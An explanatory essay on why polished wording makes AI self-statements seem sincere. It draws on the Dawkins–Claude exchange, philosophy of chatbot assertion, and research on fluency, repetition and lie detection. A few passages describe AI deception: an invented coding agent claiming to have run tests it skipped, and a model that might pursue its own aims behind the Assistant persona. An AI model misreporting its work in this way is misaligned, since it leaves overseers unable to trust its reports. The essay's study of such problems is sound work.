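# Why people read rhetorical polish as sincerity in AI statements, and how to judge honesty despite it

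## What it means to judge an AI's statement about itself

AI systems often make statements about themselves. A chatbot explains why it refused a request, admits a mistake, or describes what a conversation was like for it. A program that writes software reports what it did overnight. Readers have to decide how far to believe such statements, often with little to go on but the words. A striking, well-phrased sentence can make its source seem honest whether or not it is. Psychologists study why readers make that inference. Philosophers ask whether a machine can be honest at all, and the people who test AI systems for safety have to grade honesty even if that question is unsettled.

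### An answer that nobody can check

In *When Dawkins met Claude*, an essay published in the online magazine UnHerd on 2 May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described a day of "intensive conversation" with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. At the end, he asked, "Claude, what is it like to be Claude?" The question comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature.

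Claude's answer, Example A, began, "I genuinely don't know with any certainty what my inner life is". It said it might not have one at all and, citing Nagel and his bat, that it could not settle Nagel's question. It then described what seemed to be happening. The conversation "has felt… genuinely engaging", but when it came to whether that amounted to pleasure or satisfaction, Claude wrote, "I honestly can't say". The biologist Jerry Coyne quoted a little more of the answer in *Dawkins* (2026), on the site Why Evolution Is True. Dawkins had been asking for sonnets in the manner of various poets, and Claude also reported something like aesthetic satisfaction when a poem comes together, giving a Kipling refrain as an example. Nobody can check the answer directly, because no existing instrument can show whether the conversation felt like anything to Claude.

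Dawkins stated his position as a question: if these machines are not conscious, what more could it take to convince a doubter? He based his argument on the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. He proposed that the longer and more searching the interrogation, the stronger the case for consciousness in a machine that passes. Commentators disagree about how sure he was. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* (2026) that he came away believing Claude was conscious. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, defended him as leaning heavily that way but hedging with reasonable humility. Häggström's reading fits with Dawkins's decision to put his conclusion as a question.

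The science writer James Gleick was more critical in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. He quoted Claude's answer as far as "I honestly can't say" and commented: "Honestly! For Dawkins this pushed all the right buttons." He also pointed to the allusion to Nagel, whose paper was no doubt in Claude's training data. He argues that a frank manner and a well-placed reference impressed Dawkins, though neither is evidence of an inner life.

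Gleick's remark is a guess about what swayed Dawkins. Dawkins gave other reasons, including the sonnets, and his most quoted line, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!", was a response to Claude's comments on a novel he was writing, as Gleick's own account shows. But the remark is a good general hypothesis because researchers can test it by removing "genuinely" and "honestly" from an answer, leaving the claims unchanged, and checking whether readers believe it less.

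Before Dawkins, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had interests and that people should use it only with its consent, according to Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss in ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). Koplin and Moss add that roughly one in three chatbot users has at some point thought their chatbot might be conscious.

### An answer that anyone with the logs can check

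Most self-statements that matter at work are more ordinary. For example, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision) might finish a job and report on its tests, the small automatic checks that show whether the code works. A plain report would be "I ran all the tests. Two failed." A polished one would be "I would rather tell you this plainly than let a green tick flatter us both: I ran all the tests, and two failed." (Testing systems display a green tick when every test passes.) This pair is Example B, and both versions are invented.

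Both versions of Example B make the same two claims about the tests. An engineer can quickly check these in the logs, which automatically record which commands ran and what they returned. The polished version also makes a small claim about motive, that the agent would rather be plain than flattering. That claim is the part of the sentence most likely to win a reader over, but the engineer cannot verify it because test logs don't record motives.

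### Five terms

A *self-statement* is an AI system's statement about itself, for example about its actions, reasons, errors, knowledge, feelings or values. *Polish* means the qualities of wording that can change without changing the claims, such as ease of reading, rhythm, imagery, balance and apt phrasing. A statement is *sincere* if it matches what the speaker believes or intends, and *accurate* if it matches the facts, whatever the speaker believes. *Perceived honesty* is how honest a reader judges the speaker to be.

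Sincerity and accuracy are separate, which is easiest to see with a human speaker, since nobody doubts that a human programmer has beliefs. Suppose a programmer sends her manager the plain report from Example B and believes every word, but a settings file made the test run skip a folder of tests without warning. Her report is sincere but inaccurate. If she instead thinks five tests failed and writes "two" to look better, but three of the five failures were a display error, her report is insincere but happens to be accurate.

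Perceived honesty can change even when her beliefs and the test results don't. A manager who likes her believes the report, while one who caught her cutting corners last month does not. She can also replace the plain wording with the green-tick wording without changing what happened or what she thinks happened. An experiment could test whether this changes what the manager thinks.

In Gleick's reading, Dawkins inferred sincerity from polish and then accuracy from sincerity. Both steps need support. Even if Claude had been entirely sincere in Example A, it could have been wrong about itself, as people often are about their own motives.

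### How a language model comes to speak as an assistant

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting text well requires modelling people. For example, if Linda asks David for a job reference in a story, unaware that he wants the job himself, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants to continue the story sensibly. At this stage the model will continue any text in any voice. Koplin and Moss note that it may answer a question, or may treat it as dialogue from a crime novel and continue the story. Developers then format the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust the model until those lines are helpful, accurate and rated well by people or programs. Some developers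 also describe the character they want in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Developers can also train for manner. *An Introduction to Character Training*, in the RLHF Book, describes removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data.

### Can a chatbot be sincere?

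Sincerity requires a speaker with beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is one. They usually approach the question by asking whether a chatbot can assert something, meaning put it forward as true. If it can't, it can't make sincere assertions or lie.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the case that chatbots can make assertions. Developers tune chatbots to give true and informative answers, so the purpose of those answers is arguably to inform people. Chatbots also seem to ask, warn, quote and pretend, and users accept a falsehood in a short story but object to the same falsehood in reply to a factual question. When a user challenges a claim, a good chatbot will defend it, give reasons or withdraw it, much as a person would.

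The objections are still serious. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On that view, a machine can be sincere only if it can choose to be insincere. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker who asserts something puts credibility at stake, and that losing it has to be bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a complaints button, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to correction, yet nobody would say that it had asserted a temperature or suffered for getting it wrong. Chatbots, in their view, lack the interests that would make a loss of credibility bad for them. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz raise a similar doubt about apologies, which chatbots make very often. They argue that a chatbot that says sorry is echoing what humans say at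 such moments, and that there is reason to doubt that it is the kind of agent that can apologise.

Williams and Bayne place chatbots' statements in a middle category they call proto-assertion. They think chatbots, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day, have some of what assertion requires, in a partial and faltering form. Part of their evidence is a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA-family models that tracked whether an input sentence was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false.

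If that is right, "honest" has a weaker version of its ordinary meaning, which is that the output matches a belief-like state in the system. This standard is workable for Example B. The agent may represent that it skipped some tests while reporting that it ran them all, and a researcher could in principle find the mismatch. Example A is harder because even if a researcher found a state that represents "this conversation is engaging", it would still be unclear whether anything felt engaging.

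Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot output does not literally mean anything, and that users play a game of make-believe in which a character talks to them. His test case is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words back into questions. Its inventor's secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, though the story is usually told as an example of delusion.

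He argues that people can still learn from such a game, as they do from a pocket calculator, because the marks on the screen reliably correspond to the right answers. On this account, *honest* can only mean reliable. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes a related argument without appealing to make-believe. Even if the output is only "quasi-assertion", what matters for passing on knowledge may be only that a prior information state reliably causes the sentence. On either account, an engineer can learn how far to trust reports like Example B by comparing a few hundred of them with their logs, but Example A contains nothing that can be compared.

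Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, and there does seem to be one. The Dawkins case is also a problem for Mallory's view. Dawkins wrote that he totally forgets he is talking to machines. A keen theatregoer might say something similar about a play, but wouldn't then argue in print, as Dawkins did, that the character might really be conscious. Mallory allows that some users are mistaken about what they are talking to, though how many is an empirical question.

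Others attribute the sincerity to someone other than the AI. The philosopher Philip Nickel describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father, rather than the daughter, is responsible for what she says in the shop, and a company might be responsible for its chatbot in the same way. But Williams and Bayne observe that nobody has the father's role in an ordinary chatbot conversation. No person composed or approved the answer that Dawkins received, for example. The idea fits better where an organisation endorses a system's output in advance, as a police department might with automated traffic fines.

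The training process suggests another view, that a character is speaking. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to the language model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what David wants in the story about Linda. On this view, the Assistant is sincere when its words match its beliefs. Anthropic's standard has this form. According to the passage quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true".

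A character can be sincere and still badly wrong about the system that produces it. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Nothing suggests it was trying to fool anyone. Marks and colleagues also leave open the more worrying possibility that the underlying model has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them, in which case the character's honesty would not guarantee the system's.

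Role-play makes it harder to tell whether an AI's false statement is a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers tests that prompt a model to say false things. The model may only be playing a deceptive character, without intending to create a false belief in anyone, so a detector would have no deceptive intent to find.

It also matters which character is talking. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the openly released model OLMo described itself in three incompatible ways depending on how the researchers framed the request. As an assistant it denied having human-like consciousness, but in one diary task it wrote up a human being's day. Claude's character is presumably steadier, but Anthropic helped make it so. According to the same paper, Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to remain uncertain about its own consciousness, neither asserting nor denying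 it. Example A does this. So the answer to Dawkins may have been sincere in the only sense this view allows, which is that a character said what that character thinks, but a reader would be no closer to knowing whether the conversation had felt like anything.

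## How ease of reading becomes a feeling of truth

Gleick guessed that the wording of Claude's answer moved Dawkins. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied one way wording could do that, through *processing fluency*, the ease a reader feels in taking in a text. Much of that ease has nothing to do with what the text claims. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources of this ease that include the contrast between letters and background, the font, the readability of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

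### From ease to belief

One example in Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) is the claim that the liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium. A reader judging whether this is true first searches memory for anything relevant, such as which metals are liquid or what a chemistry teacher once said, and probably looks for support before objections. If "mercury" comes to mind, the reader can reject the claim. If nothing decisive does, the reader may go by how the claim feels.

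When a sentence is easy to read, the reader feels the ease without noticing its cause, which might be clear type or having seen the sentence before. Because the reader is judging whether the claim is true, he or she takes the ease as a sign that it is. This is a mistake about what caused the feeling, so people should be able to correct it. Someone who notices that large, clear type made a sentence easy to read has no reason to count that ease in the claim's favour.

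### Repetition

The simplest way to make a sentence easier to read is to show it twice. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and similar subjects. Few students were likely to know which were true. One false statement, reprinted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Only some of the statements appeared in every session. Students came to rate these repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether they were true or false, but their ratings of the others did not change.

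Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and measured the effect in standard deviations, which describe how widely ratings spread. People rated statements 0.39 standard deviations truer the second time they encountered them than the first, and rated repeated statements about 0.5 standard deviations truer than new ones in the same session.

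Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated an effect size of 0.37. At that size, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one roughly six times in ten. The effect varied widely across studies. It was only 0.17 for news headlines, and repetition did not reliably raise ratings of extremely implausible statements.

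The later effect of repetition was only 0.10 when participants judged a statement's truth at the first reading, compared with 0.42 when they did something irrelevant, such as rating how interesting it was, and 0.47 when they simply read it. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. So asking "is this true?" at the first reading probably protects a reader better than a standing reminder that chatbots make mistakes, though Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to fade after about two days. Neither incentives for accuracy nor relevant knowledge removed the effect. The finding about knowledge is hard to reconcile with the sequence above, in which people consult memory first and rely on feeling only where memory falls short.

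Repetition can also raise belief in ways other than making a statement easier to read. People may remember having met a claim before and treat that as evidence for it. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl, 2009) treats this as a deliberate process, separate from the automatic gain in ease. Ye and colleagues describe another possibility, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links between a statement's concepts in memory, so the statement seems more coherent the next time. To show that ease alone can raise belief, researchers therefore had to vary how easy it was to read statements that people had not seen before.

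### Print and rhyme

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours on a white screen. According to a published summary, 229 undergraduates judged 32 such statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in red or blue, which are easy to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that.

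Colour has no bearing on where Osorno is, and no participant had read the statements earlier in the experiment, so this is cleaner evidence for the effect of ease than the repetition studies provide. Ease alone can raise belief, though perhaps not by much, since the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the size of the repetition effect.

Neither experiment changed a statement's wording. The study that comes closest to testing polish is about rhyme, and it grew out of a puzzle about proverbs. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) report that American students rated the familiar saying "opposites attract" as more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence making the same claim about people with divergent interests and personalities. People still believe the saying even though the equally familiar "birds of a feather flock together" contradicts it. But ease of reading is not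 the only thing in a familiar proverb's favour, because, as The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* points out, a reader might reason that a saying has lasted for centuries because there is some truth in it.

For *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that neither they nor their participants knew. They made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym that did not rhyme. "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches", and "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants, 100 of them by one account, rated how accurately the sayings described human behaviour. They rated the rhyming originals as more accurate than the altered versions, but the advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned them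 to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its content.

The effect of the caution suggests that participants had let the sound of a line affect how true they judged it to be, without realizing it. If they had believed on reflection that rhyme was a sign of truth, a reminder to separate the two would have given them no reason to change their ratings.

Some of the difference could come from a slightly worse word rather than the missing rhyme, because "unmasks" is not a perfect substitute for "reveals" and whoever coined the saying presumably chose the word that fitted best. The rhyme effect is also less well established than it is well known, since nobody seems to have published a direct replication in the quarter of a century since the study.

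### Ease as a learned cue

Christian Unkelbach proposed in 2007 that people learn to associate ease with truth, which would explain why ease feels like truth rather than like beauty or nothing in particular. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) argue that people cannot directly observe whether an unfamiliar claim is true, but they can feel how easy it is to process. On this account, people use ease to judge truth because, in their experience, true claims tend to be easier to process.

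True statements may plausibly be easier to process because people encounter them more often. For example, people who correctly name the capital of Australia all say Canberra, while those who get it wrong name several different cities, so the correct answer is repeated more and becomes more familiar. However, in experiments with 712 people, participants found true statements easier to read only when they already knew them to be true. When they didn't know the answer, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. Ease of reading may therefore depend on what people believe rather than on what is true.

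If people learned to treat ease as a sign of truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this by training participants on statements where the easy ones were mostly false, and afterwards they tended to judge easy statements false. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015) describes two experiments on the limits of this retraining. The link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Participants who had learned to distrust high-contrast type did not extend that distrust to repeated statements. If wording works in the same way, a reader who has learned to discount a chatbot's stock phrases may still be persuaded by its rhythm.

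On this account, readers can reasonably take ease of reading as a sign of truth where the two go together. For example, the editors who fix a textbook's clumsy sentences also remove its errors, so a reader who finds a chapter easy to follow has some reason to trust it. The same habit misleads when a source can make false claims as easy to read as true ones, and readers cannot tell from the ease alone which kind of source they have.

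### The trouble with accents

Speech should show the same effect, since an unfamiliar accent makes words harder to understand. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) had listeners rate trivia statements on a line from definitely false to definitely true. Listeners rated the statements as less true when they heard them in a foreign accent. In a further experiment, the researchers told participants that the study was testing whether accents undermine credibility. According to Medical Xpress' *Foreign accents make speakers seem less truthful to listeners* (2010), this removed the effect for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

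Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. One team ran three studies with almost the same method and did not find it. Barlow and colleagues, in *Effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (2024), cite several studies that did. But in their own close, preregistered replication of a 2021 experiment with Polish-accented English, neither the accent nor earlier practice in listening to it changed how much people believed the statements. The replication tracker FORRT lists this as a failed replication in its entry on the 2021 experiment.

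This failure to reproduce the result is only weak evidence against the theory. The accent did not make the statements harder to understand, so listeners may have had no difficulty to mistake for falsehood. Accents are also a poor test because they suggest where a speaker comes from. A listener who rates a foreign speaker lower could be reacting to the effort of understanding or to prejudice.

The repetition effect is well supported and small to medium in size. The print effect is smaller, and the evidence for the rhyme and accent effects is weaker. None of these experiments used balanced sentences or apt images, the kinds of polish readers notice in a chatbot's answers.

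### A true claim is not an honest speaker

The participants in all these studies judged whether a claim was true or accurate, not whether a speaker was sincere, and an aphorism on a page hardly has a speaker. The two judgments are easy to confuse. Coglode's popular summary of the rhyme study is titled *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*, although its text correctly says that participants rated accuracy.

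When a statement feels true, its speaker may also seem honest. This link is weak for most claims, because a sincere speaker can be wrong, like the programmer with the faulty settings file. It is stronger when speakers describe their own motives. The polished agent in Example B says that it would rather be plain than flattering, and anyone who believes this already thinks the agent is honest, at least on this occasion. If ease of reading makes claims feel truer in general, it could make this one feel truer too, and so make the agent seem more honest. That is an inference from experiments on trivia, which included no claims by speakers about their own motives.

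How easily a speaker seems to answer also affects how sincere they sound. In *Slow lies*, Ziano and Wang (2021) ran 14 experiments with 7,565 participants to test whether people think slow answers are less sincere. In one, 1,133 people listened to recordings of someone saying they had liked a friend's cake or denying they had stolen money from an employer. The researchers inserted silence between question and answer, leaving the words and voice unchanged. A two-second pause lowered sincerity ratings by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and a five-second pause lowered them by about 0.8. A ten-second pause lowered them no further than a five-second one.

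The effect was larger on video. Participants watched a suspect deny a theft to a police officer, either at once or after about five seconds. They judged the quick suspect guilty 40% of the time and the slow one 73%.

Ziano and Wang traced this to a guess about what the speaker is doing during the pause. In a written scenario, Michelle's friend asks whether she likes the film they are watching, and she says yes. When she took two seconds to answer, readers thought it more likely that she was suppressing another thought. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the delay with a sentence saying that she seemed to be suppressing another thought, and her sincerity rating fell from 4.97 to 3.31. A sentence suggesting that she was improvising her answer had a similar effect.

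If the guess about suppression drives the effect, a pause should do less harm when there is a more innocent explanation for it, or when the answer is one that nobody would invent to please. The ratings from three of the experiments fit this:

| Situation | Length of delay | Sincerity, immediate answer | Sincerity, delayed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend calls your cake "really good" | 15 seconds | 6.01 | 4.84 |
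| A friend calls your cake "really bad" | 15 seconds | 6.21 | 5.78 |
| A man denies stealing candy earlier today | 10 seconds | 4.65 | 3.03 |
| A man denies stealing candy ten years ago | 10 seconds | 4.07 | 3.61 |
| A suspect denies theft; viewers get no instruction | 5 seconds | 4.20 | 2.58 |
| A suspect denies theft; viewers must ignore speed | 5 seconds | 4.16 | 3.18 |

Someone who pauses for fifteen seconds before insulting a cake still seems sincere, because nobody needs that long to make up something rude. People may reason the same way when a speaker volunteers faults. A man who pauses before answering a question about candy from ten years ago may just be trying to remember. In that case, the difference in perceived sincerity between slow and fast answers was too small to rule out chance.

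In the last two rows, the instruction to ignore speed reduced the effect from 1.40 standard deviations to 0.84, so more than half of it remained. People who try to discount style by willpower may therefore only partly succeed. Ziano and Wang suggest that courts could sometimes give judges a written transcript instead of a recording, so that they don't hear the pauses.

These experiments show that something besides the content of an answer can change how sincere the speaker seems. Unlike the earlier fluency experiments, they varied how easily the speaker seemed to produce the answer, not how easy it was to understand. "Yes, I do" is just as easy to understand after two seconds as after none. Readers could make a similar guess from polish, but it could go either way. A polished sentence might suggest that the speaker had nothing to suppress, or that someone drafted it beforehand, which is close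 to fabrication. Ziano and Wang also used only simple questions with short answers, and all their participants were American, British or French.

People seem to interpret a chatbot's pause differently from a person's. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that users' trust ratings stayed high even when the chatbot took 20 seconds to reply. Several users excused the wait because the answers were good, and one wondered whether the internet connection had dropped. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users commonly saw the wait as a sign of effort when a chatbot displayed its thinking. Those with an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to understand them, and those with an expert one thought it was working on a better suggestion. Trust is not the same as perceived honesty, and neither experiment involved a chatbot denying a theft. But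 if a pause that makes a person look evasive makes a chatbot look hard-working, findings about human speakers can't be assumed to apply to AI systems, and the effects of polish need to be tested on AI statements directly.

### Restating the claim in dull words

A reader can roughly check whether style is affecting their judgment by restating the claim in dull words and seeing whether they believe it less. Just as Ziano and Wang's transcript removes pauses, the restatement removes the original style, so the reader no longer has to ignore it.

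Put plainly, the polished report in Example B claims that the agent ran all the tests, that two failed, and that the agent prefers accurate reports to pleasing ones. An engineer might believe the first two claims as readily in this plain version. If the third now looks like something any program could print, it was persuasive earlier because of the green tick and the sentence's balanced phrasing.

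Example A can be restated in the same way: Claude might have no inner life, and does not know for certain. The conversation seemed engaging to it, but it does not know whether this amounted to pleasure. Readers who took the original as evidence of an inner life can ask whether this version is also evidence of one, and whether they would have written to a magazine about it.

The check can mislead in both directions. It can miss an effect of wording because the dull version is the reader's second encounter with the claim, and repetition raises belief even when the words change. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition raised belief at least as much when the statement was reworded as when it was repeated exactly, although only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording. A reader whose belief holds steady may therefore have lost some confidence when the polish was removed and regained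 it through repetition. It is better to give the dull version to a colleague who has not seen the original, and compare the two judgements. With only two people, any difference may come from the readers rather than the wording, so an important decision calls for several readers of each version.

Belief can also fall for the wrong reason. A restatement may change the claim without anyone noticing. For example, Claude wrote that it did not know "with any certainty" what its inner life is. Summarizing this as "I don't know" turns a hedge into plain ignorance. A clumsy restatement may also lower belief because it is harder to read than ordinary prose. Readers who know the purpose of the exercise may rate the dull version lower to show that they can see through fine writing, or refuse to do so to show that the writing never swayed them.

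Sometimes the wording of a claim is evidence. If a programmer describes a fault in one exact and vivid sentence, the sentence may show that she understands the fault, and a vague paraphrase loses that evidence. A reader who believes a claim less after paraphrasing it therefore has reason to check what the original wording added, but not to conclude that the claim is false.

Steady belief in a claim doesn't show that it is true either. "I ran all the tests" is plainly worded, but the logs may show that the agent ran none of them.

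## Why confident and candid-sounding speakers seem honest

Readers who cannot check a claim often judge the speaker instead. An engineer with no time to open the logs may consider whether the AI agent seems honest. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge one another's honesty. People are poor at it, and they give weight to confidence and apparent frankness, which a dishonest speaker can also display.

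### How well people spot lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges met each speaker briefly and had no training or equipment. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have given 50% correct. The judges got 54% correct, identifying 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

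Part of that pattern is a general readiness to believe. The judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, or 57% of everything they heard. Someone who believed 57% of statements at random would have been right about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies. The judges were right about 61% and 47%, only four percentage points better on each. Bond and DePaulo resist calling this difference negligible, since it is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists have measured, but it is very little help in deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

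Bond and DePaulo blame a double standard. People see their own lies as minor and practical, but other liars as wicked and tormented. They expect a liar to fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak, so they suspect speakers who do. But a liar who feels no shame may show none of these signs, and an honest witness may show all three because they are terrified of being disbelieved. The pooled studies show that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them.

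A chatbot's text shows no fidgeting or averted eyes. If people become suspicious because they believe liars show these signs, chatbots have an advantage over nervous humans, whatever the chatbots claim.

### Honest demeanour

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo compared individuals. Judges hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, although some were more trusting than others. Speakers differed much more, and some seemed credible whether they were lying or telling the truth. How credible a speaker seemed affected the verdict more than any other difference between individuals.

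The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this quality honest demeanour, the manner that makes a speaker seem truthful, whether or not they are. He and his colleagues identified 11 indicators that combine to create a single impression, and Levine reports that different audiences, even in different cultures, form the same impression of a speaker. He argues that for most people, honest demeanour is uncorrelated with actual honesty.

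In experiments published in 2011, Timothy Levine's team selected some speakers whose manner matched their honesty and others whose manner was misleading. Judges did well when the truth-tellers looked honest and the liars looked shifty, and badly when it was the other way round. An ordinary study contains both kinds of speaker, so accuracy averages out to near 50%.

Levine attributes the few points above chance to a small number of very bad liars. If one liar in ten gave himself away and judges tossed a coin for the rest, they would catch 55% of the lies without any real skill. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, a later analysis of more than 45,000 judgements, used several messages from each speaker to separate the speaker's effect from the message's. It found that some messages were easier to judge than others, but did not find that some speakers were easier to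 judge than others. That fits with honest demeanour, because a man who always looks honest is easy to judge correctly when he tells the truth and hard to judge correctly when he lies. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a few people are transparent liars.

Skilful wording may help a speaker seem honest by making them seem competent. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined 66 cues across 153 samples and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation doesn't prove that seeming competent makes someone seem honest, but such an effect would explain how a reference to Nagel could make Claude seem more sincere.

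### Truth-default theory

Most of the time, people don't consider whether a speaker is lying. According to Levine's truth-default theory, they believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from someone else. Laboratory studies of lie detection override this default by asking participants to look for lies.

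The default is sensible when most speakers are honest. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the 2006 data with this theory in mind and questions the usual even mix of truths and lies. Suppose that 90 of every 100 statements are honest. A judge with the 2006 success rates would classify about 60 of the 100 correctly. Someone who believed everything would classify 90 correctly but would accept all ten lies.

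So believing a speaker by default is only as reliable as the speaker's record. A manager who has worked with a programmer for years has some idea how often her reports are accurate, but someone using a new coding agent does not. The usual triggers for suspicion, such as an obvious motive or a shifty manner, don't help much either, because an agent that claims to have run tests it skipped has neither. The logs show that the tests were skipped, but the engineer will see this only if something prompts her to look.

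### Confidence

Confidence makes people less likely to check whether a speaker is right. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that the confidence of the forecasts roughly matched how often they came true, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable they seemed. Psychologists call this use of confidence to judge knowledge the confidence heuristic.

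Confidence can backfire when the speaker makes a visible mistake. Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. A witness who was absolutely sure seemed more credible than one who admitted uncertainty, but less credible in versions where the witness put the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. In a second study, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they favoured the other.

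MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid sign that a speaker is right until they see evidence of how well calibrated the speaker is. People reading chatbot answers may never see that evidence.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when the evidence is missing or costs something. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each had an adviser, who was in fact fictional. Some advisers were highly confident in their estimates and others were not, and half of each group were wrong about all five photographs.

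When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. When they got no feedback, they moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and only 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, with no detectable difference between advisers who were right and those who were wrong.

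A third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one ticket in a prize lottery. Of the participants with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore made people less likely to discover that it was unjustified. A confident adviser was about twice as persuasive as an unconfident one (83% against 42%) among participants who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers and non-buyers may already have differed in other ways, such as how careful they were.

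Example B resembles the third group because the engineer can check the agent's report, but only by spending a few minutes reading the logs. If she behaves like these students, she will check confident reports less often, whether or not they are correct. An organisation could avoid this by randomly selecting reports to check, before anyone reads them. Example A resembles the group with no feedback, except that there is no feedback to buy.

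Claude's answer was full of hedges, though, so it wasn't confident in the ordinary sense. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seems certain. Whether a chatbot has an inner life is highly uncertain, so a reflective reader would probably be suspicious of a flat yes or no. Dawkins may have found Claude more credible because it wouldn't give one. The advisers in that paper were humans forecasting things like investments and sports, but experiments with language models have tested hedging directly.

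### Candour

A speaker seems especially trustworthy when arguing against his own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Listeners can attribute a criminal's request for lighter sentences to self-interest, but self-interest doesn't explain why he would want stronger law enforcement, so they are more inclined to think he believes what he is saying.

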